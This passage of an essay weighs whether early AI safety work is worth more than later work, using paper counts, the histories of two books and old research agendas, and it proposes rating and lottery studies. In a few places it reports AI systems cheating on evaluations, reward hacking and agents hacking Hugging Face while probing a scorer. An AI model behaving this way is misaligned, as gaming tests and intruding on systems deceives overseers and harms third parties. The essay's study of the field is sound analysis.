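Estimates of how much less a newcomer adds today depend heavily on whether work is measured by technical staff or by papers. At 21% annual growth, the staff would be almost four times as large in 2026 as in 2019, while the number of papers rose 111-fold. If returns are logarithmic, the value of a further unit of work fell over those seven years to about a quarter of its earlier level by the first measure and about a hundredth by the second.

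The paper count probably exaggerates the growth. It excludes preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears. If early researchers mostly wrote for internet forums and later ones submit to conferences, part of the rise comes from a change in where people publish. The conferences also accepted over four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019.

The number of conference papers per technical worker is a misleading measure of output per person, because most of the 2025 authors were not among the 600 technical workers counted that year. The ratio rose nearly eightfold, from 48 papers for 300 workers in 2022 to 744 for 600 in 2025.

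In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. The number with such a link therefore grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew from 4 to 804. (The search for links missed roughly a tenth of them, which is too few to change the picture.)

This matters for Cotton-Barratt's second model, which requires earlier work to draw people into the field. The founders may have made the subject respectable enough for outsiders to take up, or the outsiders may have come because of the technology. The share of safety papers jumped most between 2023 and 2024, about as soon as researchers alarmed or intrigued by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could have had papers accepted. That timing makes the technology the likelier explanation, at least for the recent growth.

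### Was *Superintelligence* the first serious book?

The main ideas in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), usually cited as the first serious book on the dangers of AI, were not new. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and so would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as people could keep it under control. The novelist Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that building such a machine might lead to human extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) classes this earlier work as speculation and dates more formal work from the 2000s.

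Much of that work came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote at length about how to design an AI that would act for humanity's benefit. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both would help it achieve that goal. Bostrom had been writing about existential risks since 2001, and had already published his example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because somebody told it to make as many as possible.

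James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, published *Our Final Invention* for general readers in October 2013, nine months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Barrat's title echoes Good's sentence, and both books make the same basic case that humans may lose control of machines more intelligent than they are.

If being earlier were enough to make a book more valuable, Barrat's should have had a greater effect than Bostrom's, yet people seldom name it as the start of anything. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher publishing with a university press, gathered the scattered arguments into one systematic treatment that academics could take seriously. We could call his the first *serious* book for that reason, but we would then be choosing the first book in hindsight, which favours early authors. A list of first books drawn up at the end of 2013 would have included Barrat's.

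### What changed after the book

In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) traces several effects of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised the book, and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In October 2015, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Musk also made a donation that Ough describes as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

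The gift is the most concrete item on that list, but the book may not have caused it. In June 2014, shortly before the book came out, Musk told CNBC that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a technology he thought could be dangerous. A month earlier, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists had published a similar warning in the *Independent*. Musk was already worried, though Bostrom's book could have led him to give more, or to give sooner.

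Burden et al. write only that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the later surge in research and funding, and they name deep learning as another cause. From 2012, neural networks with many layers became very good at recognising images and playing games. People who would have ignored a book about intelligent machines in 2005 could now see the machines improving. Because the book came out within two years of these advances, either could explain the rise in funding after 2014.

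The grant that started Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is at least as good a candidate as *Superintelligence* for the contribution that mattered most. Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, nine years before the book came out, and the grant paid for a few people for three years. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time there before they helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind every major language model. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at FHI, and dozens of former staff now work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. It is easy to credit the book with these achievements, and it presumably helped FHI to attract money and people. But Bostrom wrote it at FHI, and without the grant there might have been no institute, and perhaps no book. He had set out to write about catastrophic risks in general, and the chapter on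 AI grew until it replaced the rest.

Five years after the book came out, the three main conferences accepted only nine safety papers between them. If the book had a large effect on research, the effect came slowly, through people it brought into the field who later hired or funded others. The foundation Open Philanthropy, for example, is credited in 120 of the conference papers, about ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder.

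### What might have happened without it

Ough gives a rare explicit judgement about what would have happened otherwise, though it concerns FHI as a whole. He writes that without FHI, the world would still have invented AI governance and come to consider whether digital minds can feel, but it would have had fewer trained people and been slower to notice the dangers.

On this view, the pioneers mostly gave the world lead time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 puts a rough limit on how much, because after that few people needed persuading that AI might become powerful. Without *Superintelligence*, the subject might have reached a wide audience a year or two later, through Barrat, Hawking or some other author, or at worst about eight years later. If the whole field had grown at the same 21% a year but started two years later, it would have had about 410 technical staff in 2025 instead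 of 600, and with an eight-year delay it would have had about 130. Both estimates overstate the loss, since a field that started late would probably have grown faster once chatbots had alarmed people.

It is unclear whether the effect was good or bad, as well as how large it was. In the comments on his post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), about the book of the same name, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued that Yudkowsky's warnings drew the attention of Musk and other wealthy people to the possibility of human-level AI, and that this attention directly contributed to the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. *Superintelligence* can't have influenced the founding of DeepMind in 2010, but OpenAI was founded the year after the book came out. Ough also raises the possibility that Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive, would have been less aware of the power of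 advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

If the early warnings sped up the race to build the systems they warned about, a larger counterfactual effect means they did more harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it made models better behaved but also turned them into products people would pay for. Bostrom himself told Ough that it was too early to tell whether FHI had been good or bad.

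One of Aaronson's readers doubted that anyone had used the ten-year head start to accomplish anything significant on aligning AI, because most useful work requires an AI to work on. Aaronson agreed that in 2008 he had not known what the people warning him wanted him to do, and he still thought it had been fair to ask.

### A book on the same subject eleven years later

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. "It" is a superintelligent AI, and the book calls for an international ban on building one. Many people had already written about the danger, so on the simplest version of the claim that earlier contributions are worth more, the book should have added little. Its argument was old even for Yudkowsky and Soares. According to *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's critical review in Asterisk, roughly the first two-thirds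 of the book tells a story that had already appeared on mailing lists and blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller. *Superintelligence* had also been a bestseller, but bestseller lists compare a book's sales with those of other books in the same week, so they don't show which of the two reached more people.

Endorsements are easier to compare. The earlier book had a few very famous admirers. MIRI collected a longer list for the later one, including many scientists and academics. The announcement, *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that its author had expected far fewer people to put their names to such a blunt title. Newspaper critics were divided on the later book. Stephen Marche likened it to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*, while the *Guardian* made it Book of the Day.

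The book's best documented political effect was on Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book itself convinced Casar that AI could threaten human survival. On 23 September 2026, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause the development of the most advanced systems until new rules exist, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

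A book that leads to a bill within about a year has done well, even if the bill fails. But Mowshowitz's report is second-hand, and Congress had other reasons to act by then. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the company and its competitors were building systems they would not be able to control. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) and the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* both link lawmakers' surge of interest to warnings from inside Anthropic.

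Polling supports their account. The pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that the importance of AI to voters rose as much in one week of September 2026 as in the whole previous year. The book had been on sale for nearly all of that year. Soares also noticed the change. He used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but about six representatives came with urgent questions to a Washington meeting planned with one.

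The book may still have prepared people to act, as Mowshowitz believes. A congressman who already knew the argument could respond to the news within days, and Soares was there to answer questions. This kind of influence is hard to measure because its effects appear only when something else happens. If Casar had never read the book, Sanders might have introduced much the same bill with another partner.

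Aaronson heard much the same argument around 2008 and again in 2025, and responded very differently. The first time, he agreed with most computer scientists that Yudkowsky's worries were comically premature. In 2025 he read a draft of the book and wanted governments to be much more cautious. He credited the writing, which he thought much clearer than before, and also "empirical reality", by which he meant systems that lie to people and cheat on their own tests. The later warning had much more effect on him because there were examples by then. He is only one reader, and others became convinced in 2008 and spent the following years building organisations. Still, the order in which warnings appear is a poor guide to how many people they persuade.

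The later book was also early in one respect, because few authors had asked the general public to demand a worldwide ban, though many had explained the danger. A MIRI employee wrote in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* that the institute had never before tried anything like the book and its publicity campaign. A book that comes late to its subject can still be among the first to attempt a particular task, and counting it together with every other book on the subject would understate its value.

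The two books had different kinds of success, which makes it hard to say that one did more.

| | *Superintelligence* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work it drew on | Good, Vinge, Omohundro, Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's writing of 2005 to 2008 |
| Well-known supporters | Musk, Gates, Altman | Many scientists and academics |
| Best documented effect | Encouraged Musk's gift to safety research | Persuaded Casar, who co-wrote a bill |
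| Main rival explanation | Deep learning | The Hugging Face attack and a resignation |

The most effective recruiting work for AI safety may have been *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a piece of fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote to teach people to reason better. Some young researchers privately say that it brought them to the field, but a historian who looked only at serious books would miss it.

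### What became of the early technical agendas

A research agenda is supposed to tell people what to work on, so we can check whether anybody still works on it.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors at Google, OpenAI and two universities described five ways a machine-learning system could cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as an example. The right-hand column below shows which of the five have their own category among the 17 in the classification of conference papers.

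| Problem | Example from the paper | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | No category |
| Reward hacking | It covers up a mess so that it no longer sees one | No category |
| Scalable oversight | It can only occasionally ask a person whether it is cleaning well | 164 |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a wet mop on an electrical outlet | No category |
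| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | No category, though 298 papers cover the related subject of adversarial robustness |

Scalable oversight means supervising an AI when people can't check everything it does. It has become more urgent because models now produce work that few people have the time or skill to check.

Reward hacking has no category but still happens. Aaronson mentions models that hack the criteria people use to evaluate them, and some of the automated researchers in Chen's experiment cheated. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

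Work on distributional shift continues under several names. One is adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a system fail. It was the largest area of safety research at the conferences from 2020 to 2022, until interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, overtook it in 2023. Much of the other research on unfamiliar inputs probably counts as reliability, which the classification keeps separate from safety.

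Side effects and safe exploration have largely disappeared as separate research subjects. Around 2018 to 2020, researchers published several methods for penalising a system that changes its surroundings more than it needs to, and tested them mostly in small simulated worlds. One likely reason for the decline is that the field moved from robots and game-playing programs, which learn everything by trial and error, to language models, which learn from their training text that people don't want their belongings broken. The underlying problem remains, since an agent that hacks another company during a test causes a very large side effect.

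So three of the five problems are still active research subjects after ten years. Older agendas have done worse. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky's organisation planned to build a safe superintelligence itself, but later gave up that aim. He proposed that such a system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, but never turned this into a method anyone could implement. He has called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. MIRI's later research was on *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of how an ideal rational agent would reason and act. The institute closed that programme in 2024 and turned to public advocacy. Only 27 of the 2,328 conference papers are on agent foundations.

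The 2016 agenda probably lasted better because it came after four years of deep learning successes, when more was known about what advanced AI might be like. It described failures that any system trained on rewards might have. Yudkowsky had to guess what an advanced AI would be like, and he pictured an agent that calculates the best way to reach a fixed goal. This is what we would expect from Ord's point about nearsightedness, and it counts against the idea that the very first technical work is the most valuable.

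The research agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) may have lasted for reasons other than foresight. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later founded Anthropic with others. Amodei now runs the company, and several of their co-authors also became leaders in the field. They could hire people to work on the problems they had chosen. Some of those problems would also have been hard to overlook. Engineers would have studied cheating once models began to cheat on tests, even if no paper had described it in 2016. The agenda therefore made the most difference before such failures became common, when it gave machine-learning researchers a respectable way to work on safety.

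### Nearly empty subfields

AI safety is no longer a small field, but its researchers are spread very unevenly across topics. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the conference papers and alignment training for 457. Only nine papers are about *control*, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. Five are about *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. Two are about AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems can be harmed and, if so, what people owe them.

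If returns were logarithmic within each subject and all subjects mattered equally, the next paper on AI welfare would be worth over 300 times as much as the next one on interpretability. That figure shouldn't be taken literally. It would shrink a lot if we could count everything, since philosophers who write about AI welfare publish in philosophy journals, and much of the work on control and model organisms appears as preprints and company reports. The classification also put each paper in a single category, so a paper that trains a deceptive model to study it may be among the 34 on scheming and deception rather than under model organisms. Even so, somebody who joins AI safety in 2026 can find questions that have received far less attention than the field's size suggests.

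People in the field also disagree about how few people work in its central subfield. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, said that almost nobody was working directly on how to make superintelligent AI follow human values or instructions. Its two authors listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They wrote that most other people in AI safety test what models can do, assess risks, work on policy or study how current models misbehave, all of which helps only indirectly. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they weren't accusing anyone of a mistake, since neither of them worked on alignment either.

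One commenter estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting those who try to make existing models honest or supervise them better, and expected many of the lessons to carry over to more powerful systems. Another asked why interacting with a current model should disqualify somebody from working on alignment. The dispute is over whether methods that work on today's models will also work on a superintelligent one. If they won't, a newcomer joins perhaps a few dozen people rather than several hundred, and under logarithmic returns her year of work could be worth ten times as much.

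There may be good reasons why so few people work on the theory. One commenter on *PSA* said theory was in a slump because companies had used trial and error, with enough computing power and data, to build very capable AI without understanding intelligence. Another claimed that nearly every science since the eighteenth century had started with trial and error and developed theory later. Others gave general relativity as a counterexample, since Einstein derived it largely from principles, decades before anyone could test many of its predictions. If AI safety follows the usual pattern of trial and error first, most early theory would have been of little use, however few people worked on it.

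The argument for doing the theory anyway is that the first error with a superintelligent system might leave no chance to correct it. One commenter who accepted this argument admitted that theory developed without tests has a poor record, but preferred an approach that probably won't work to one that could kill everyone.

A newcomer who agrees would have few colleagues, but MIRI worked on such questions for well over a decade before it closed its programme. Abandoned work counts towards the total, so a subject that few people study today can still be well past its first easy results. But if most of MIRI's work turns out to be useless for current systems, the easy results may still be there to find.

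## How could the claim be tested in AI safety?

The claim could be tested by treating each of AI safety's couple of dozen subfields as a young field of its own. They began at different times, and together they have enough first papers and hundredth papers to compare. AI safety as a whole has only one history, and two famous books aren't enough to show how value changes between a field's first paper and its hundredth.

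### Four hypotheses

Suppose experts rate papers from these subfields without knowing who wrote them or when. The values in the middle column are illustrations.

| Hypothesis | Value of the 1st, 10th and 100th paper | Prediction the others don't share |
|---|---|---|
| Value falls steeply with rank | 100, 10, 1 | First papers beat all later ones by a wide margin |
| Only attention falls | 10, 10, 10 | Citations fall with rank but ratings stay level |
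| Value rises and then falls | 10, 50, 5 | Ratings peak after the first few papers in every subfield |
| Early work is mostly obsolete | 1, 5, 10 | Ratings depend on a paper's year more than its rank |

Citations can't separate the first two hypotheses, because both predict that the first papers will have the most.

The last two are also easy to confuse, since both put the first paper below the tenth. If value rises because somebody has to do the groundwork, it should rise in every subfield, regardless of when the subfield began. If early work is obsolete because researchers guessed wrongly about future AI, first papers from 2005 should do badly, but first papers from 2023 should do about as well as the papers that followed them, because researchers by then had language models to experiment on. Telling the two apart therefore requires comparing subfields that started in different years.

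### Rating papers at different ranks

A research team could choose twenty subfields, such as interpretability and scalable oversight, and put the papers in each in order of their first public appearance. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a better starting point than the conference papers alone, which start in 2019 and leave out preprints and forum posts. The review covered every alignment preprint on arXiv and every post on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish informal work, and also recorded approaches that failed. The team would still have to trace each subfield back to its beginning. It should include subfields that were abandoned after five papers, since leaving them out would remove many of the least successful first papers.

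From each subfield, the team takes the 1st, 3rd, 10th, 30th and 100th papers, which gives up to 100 papers in all. Somebody who won't be rating them rewrites each one as a one-page summary without names, dates or references to particular AI models. Experts then read two summaries at a time and say how many times more one result has helped to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI than the other. The team combines their answers into a value for each paper and fits

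log(value) = c + b × log(rank)

where c is a separate constant for each subfield, so that papers on important subjects don't distort the result. The slope b is the number we want. If b is −1, the hundredth paper is worth a hundredth of the first, as logarithmic returns predict. If b is −0.5, it is worth a tenth, and if b is 0, value doesn't decline at all.

A straight line would miss a rise followed by a fall. The values 10, 50 and 5 in the table give a slope of −0.15, which looks like almost no decline, so the team should also compare the average ratings at each rank.

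Logarithmic returns imply a slope of −1 only for a subfield that starts from nothing. If work in neighbouring subjects had already done as much for the subfield as twenty papers of its own, the hundredth paper would be worth about a sixth as much as the first, rather than a hundredth. The claim also compares equal amounts of work, so the team has to ask authors how long their papers took. If the hundredth paper is worth a tenth as much as the first but took ten times as many hours, an hour spent on it was worth a hundredth as much.

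A sample of 100 papers would be enough to distinguish a slope of −0.5 from both −1 and 0 if the value of a typical paper differs from the fitted line by a factor of 10. The estimated slope would then have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.28. If the typical difference is a factor of 100, the margin is about ±0.55, and an estimate of −0.5 would be compatible with either −1 or 0.

### How well can experts rate research?

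In 2018 Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their field was more important. The passage quoted in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* (2018) says 93 physicists judged 1,370 pairs. If 100 AI safety papers were compared the same number of times, each would appear in about 27 pairs.

Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that physicists preferred prize-winning discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s to later ones. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century did better than those from the first half, but there was no clear trend within the second half. Clancy argues that even a level trend is consistent with science getting harder, since later winners were the best of a much larger number of papers and should have been more impressive. Sampling papers by rank avoids this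 problem because the sample isn't limited to winners.

Judging which of two discoveries is better is much easier than judging how many times better it is. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from the effective altruism community how many times more valuable one work was than another. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

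The six raters ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how many times more valuable one work was than another. One rater's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the best work was worth about 126,000 times the worst. Another's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. The average span was 7.6. Raters also contradicted themselves. One made a series of comparisons implying that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly.

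This is a serious problem because the slope depends on ratios. On a logarithmic scale, the widest range was about 2.5 times the narrowest. If two raters with such different ranges ranked the same papers in the same order, one could produce a slope of −0.4 and the other a slope of −1. Their agreement on the order would show that value falls with rank, but not whether it falls gently or as steeply as logarithmic returns predict. The team could reduce the problem by asking all raters to use the same unit, such as how many months of a good researcher's time they would give up to keep each result.

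Sempere also found that some raters weren't sure what "value" meant, since he hadn't specified counterfactual, Shapley or total value. Linch Zhang, one of the six, commented that he had very little intuition for the counterfactual effect of research unless he had thought about it deeply. Much of the effect, he said, depends on whether something very specific happened, such as a report changing a particular funder's decision. (Zhang had also ranked a forum question of his own higher than the others did, which is a good reason not to let people rate their own work.)

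Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to value nine grants. Most of them used two methods. In one, they compared pairs of grants directly. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant in its category, then compared the reference grants with a year of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's work. In many cases, a researcher's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap. More time and discussion may make such estimates more consistent.

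After an hour's discussion, the group's final intervals mostly overlapped, but that is a low standard when one of the intervals for a grant runs from 0.1 to 1,000. The raters may have learned from one another or given in to social pressure. To check, Sempere suggested having a separate group make its own estimates. The experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 person-hours per grant. At that rate, rating 100 papers would take at most about 490 hours, or three months of one person's work, which a funder could easily afford.

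Having language models judge the papers would cost even less. But the 2026 conference dataset reports that they were poor judges of relevance to existential risk, and it does not score papers for it. It adds that human judgements of this could also be contradictory. Using a model to help write the anonymous summaries would be safer.

### Adding lead time and displacement

These ratings measure direct output. An expert who reads two summaries can compare what the papers contributed, but can't judge how soon somebody else would have contributed the same thing. A second group of researchers, who haven't seen the ratings, would have to estimate this lead time for each paper.

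The methods used in studies of scooped teams and idea twins could help, but they work best for results that rivals publish at almost the same time. Funders' files might be more useful for AI safety. Grant applications are dated and describe the applicant's plans, so a rejected one may identify a rival who gave up before publishing anything.

Lead times can matter as much as ratings. Suppose the ratings put the first paper in a subfield at 100 and the hundredth at 1, and that counterfactual value is proportional to lead time. If someone else would have written the first paper three months later and the hundredth five years later, the first is worth 5 times as much as the hundredth instead of 100 times, and the slope changes from −1 to about −0.35. If the lead times are swapped, the first is worth 2,000 times as much and the slope becomes −1.65.

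The second group should also find out what the rivals did instead. If a researcher was beaten to publication and then solved another useful problem, the calculation should include that as a benefit of displacement. It should also include the work of people who joined the field because of a paper, which a summary of the paper's technical content would not reveal. Raters could judge technical usefulness while the second group interviews people about how they entered the field, though the interviewees' memories will be unreliable.

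### Comparing applicants on either side of a funding line

The ratings also wouldn't show whether a subfield's growth caused the value of its papers to fall. Funding decisions can provide better evidence about causes. When a funder scores applications and supports those above a cutoff, applicants just above it are usually very similar to those just below. If the two groups' later output differs, the money is probably the reason. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

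A study of Soviet scientists is a good model for such a test. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its scientists lost nearly all their public funding, and the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of $500 each, about a year's salary. His foundation wanted to hand out the money within months, so it used a simple requirement of at least three publications in leading journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science*, in a draft version (Ganguli 2011), compared scientists who just met this requirement with those who just missed it. The published version (Ganguli 2017) reports that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and made them significantly more likely to stay in science.

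Much larger grants have had much smaller effects elsewhere. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) found that a US National Institutes of Health grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%. One explanation the paper considers is that unsuccessful applicants found other funding. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (2023) found that European Research Council grants had no statistically significant effect on the quantity or quality of research by applicants near the funding cutoff.

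Ganguli concluded that research money can have high marginal returns when it is scarce relative to the number of able scientists. Supporters of the claim about early contributions would expect the same of a young field with few funders. But Soviet science was not a young field, and some of its scientists earned $7 a month, so the grants kept people in research who could otherwise hardly have afforded to stay. An AI safety researcher who is refused a grant, by contrast, can often find a well-paid job in industry.

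To test the claim, someone would have to compare grant winners with unsuccessful applicants at different stages of a field's growth. If the claim is right, a grant for AI safety in 2016 should have added more than a similar grant in 2026, and a grant in a nearly empty subfield should add more than one in interpretability. Experts would also have to rate the papers both groups later wrote, instead of just counting them.

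The data for a simpler version of the test already exist. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes that train or place people in the field. All 17 score their applicants and reject most, but none has published a comparison of the people it accepted with those it rejected. Thomas-Walters proposed checking public records to see whether accepted applicants and those narrowly rejected were working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. Most programmes take too few people for a reliable answer, so she recommended pooling data across programmes.

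The design works only if scores near the line are largely luck, and some evidence suggests they are. A senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers on a ten-point scale, then rated them again later. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. One of the two strongest performers had at first been rated below average.

The comparison provides little evidence about the best applicants, who are never near the admission cutoff. A commenter who works on one such programme said that the top three of its fifteen participants often have more impact than the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters argued that the best applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help. At MATS, one of the largest research fellowships in AI safety, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without pay. Even if a programme clearly affects careers,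 its effect on the field may be smaller, since an employer may have had another candidate who was just as good.

### Lotteries and sudden changes

A funder can use a lottery to learn about stronger applicants too. The funder sets a minimum standard, draws winners at random from everyone who meets it, and follows both the winners and those not drawn. Commenters on the audit suggested that MATS try this with one intake. Ryan Kidd, who works there, objected that the mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, and that every intake matters if human-level AI is only a few years away. Another commenter worried that a lottery would be unfair to the best applicants. A supporter answered that when there are many good applicants, their ranking is largely noise, so a lottery should be ethically fine as long as the programme announces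 it in advance.

A lottery for 100 places among 200 applicants would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who work on AI safety later. Comparing the effects of an early lottery and a later one would take about 400 applicants in each to detect a difference of 20 percentage points between the two effects. The field may be too small for this at present, and a lottery held now couldn't measure the effect of a place offered in 2010.

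Sudden gains or losses of money or people can provide similar evidence about the past, as the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America did. By January 2026, the US National Science Foundation had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants. *Science under threat* (2026) compares economists at institutions that relied heavily on the foundation with those at institutions that did not.

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 might provide such a test for AI safety, since its founder's foundation had been funding work in the field. A researcher could compare subfields that lost a lot of money with subfields that lost little, using blind ratings of papers from before and after the collapse. If each lost dollar reduced the amount of valuable research more in small subfields than in large ones, that would be evidence of diminishing returns. The release of ChatGPT in the same month is less useful as a test,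 even though it drew many more people into the field, because it also changed which problems they could study. It could also distort the FTX comparison, unless the two groups of subfields benefited from it about equally.

Studying researchers who move to a new country or job can help separate the attention a paper gets from its value. Ganguli found that after Russian scientists moved to the United States, citations to their Soviet-era papers rose relative to citations to similar papers by scientists who stayed. The papers had not changed, so the extra citations reflected greater attention. A similar study could take early AI safety authors who later became leaders of large companies, and compare citations to their old papers with citations to similar papers by authors who did not. If a gap opened only after the promotions, the old papers' fame would be partly due to their authors' later careers.

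### What could bias the ratings

Even with names and dates removed, many experts will recognise a famous paper from its main idea. They may then rate its reputation instead of its content, which would make value seem to fall more steeply with rank than it does. The team can ask raters to guess each paper's author and year, then estimate the decline again without the papers they recognised. But those papers may include the best early work, so leaving them out could make the decline look too gentle. The true decline probably lies between the two estimates.

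Hindsight can bias ratings of early papers in either direction. A paper can seem obvious once everybody in its subfield has absorbed its idea, while a vague remark from 2008 can now read like a prediction. Raters could judge both how useful a result seemed given what people knew at the time and how useful it turned out to be. Only the second is directly relevant to the claim, but a large gap between the two would suggest that early researchers couldn't tell which of their work would matter.

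Twenty subfields provide only twenty first papers. If one first paper in fifty is enormously valuable, the sample has a two in three chance of containing none. The regression also describes the typical paper, while the claim is about the average. Suppose the typical first paper and the typical hundredth paper are equally valuable, but first papers usually differ from the typical value by a factor of 10 and hundredth papers by a factor of about 3. If both follow a lognormal distribution, the average first paper is worth about seven times as much as the average hundredth paper. More subfields would help with both problems, and the team should report averages as well as slopes. It must also decide how to handle harmful papers, because a negative value has no logarithm. Sempere ran into this problem when some raters gave grants negative values.

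Work on confining a dangerous AI was called "boxing" long before anyone called a subfield "control". If the team searches only for a subject's current name, it may give rank 1 to a paper that was the thirtieth on that subject. It should search for work on the problem under any name, and repeat the analysis with wider and narrower boundaries of the subject.

The first people in a subfield may also have been unusually able, so their papers could be better because of ability rather than rank. The team can separate the two by comparing papers by the same person. Someone who wrote the second paper in one subfield and the eightieth in another brought similar ability to both, although they may have been more experienced when they wrote the later one.

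The raters may share a mistake. Ruby (2024) points out in *How do we know that "good research" is good* that the best way to judge research is to see whether it works, but nobody can yet do this for methods of aligning superintelligent AI, so researchers have to rely on one another's opinions. Many of them learned the subject from its early papers and may rate those papers highly because they share the papers' assumptions. One reader of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* complained in a comment that the respondents greatly overrated the alignment community compared with the US government. A second panel, of policy experts and machine-learning researchers from outside AI safety, could show how much the slope depends on who is asked.

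Finally, recent papers have had little time to prove useful. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), Collison and Nielsen ended their comparison with the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won Nobel Prizes. A study of AI safety can't leave out the last three decades. But the subfields started at different times, so the team can compare the first paper in one with the hundredth in another from the same year, after adjusting for differences between the subfields. It can also keep the summaries and have new raters compare them again in five years. If the later papers are rated higher then, the first ratings exaggerated the advantage of going first.
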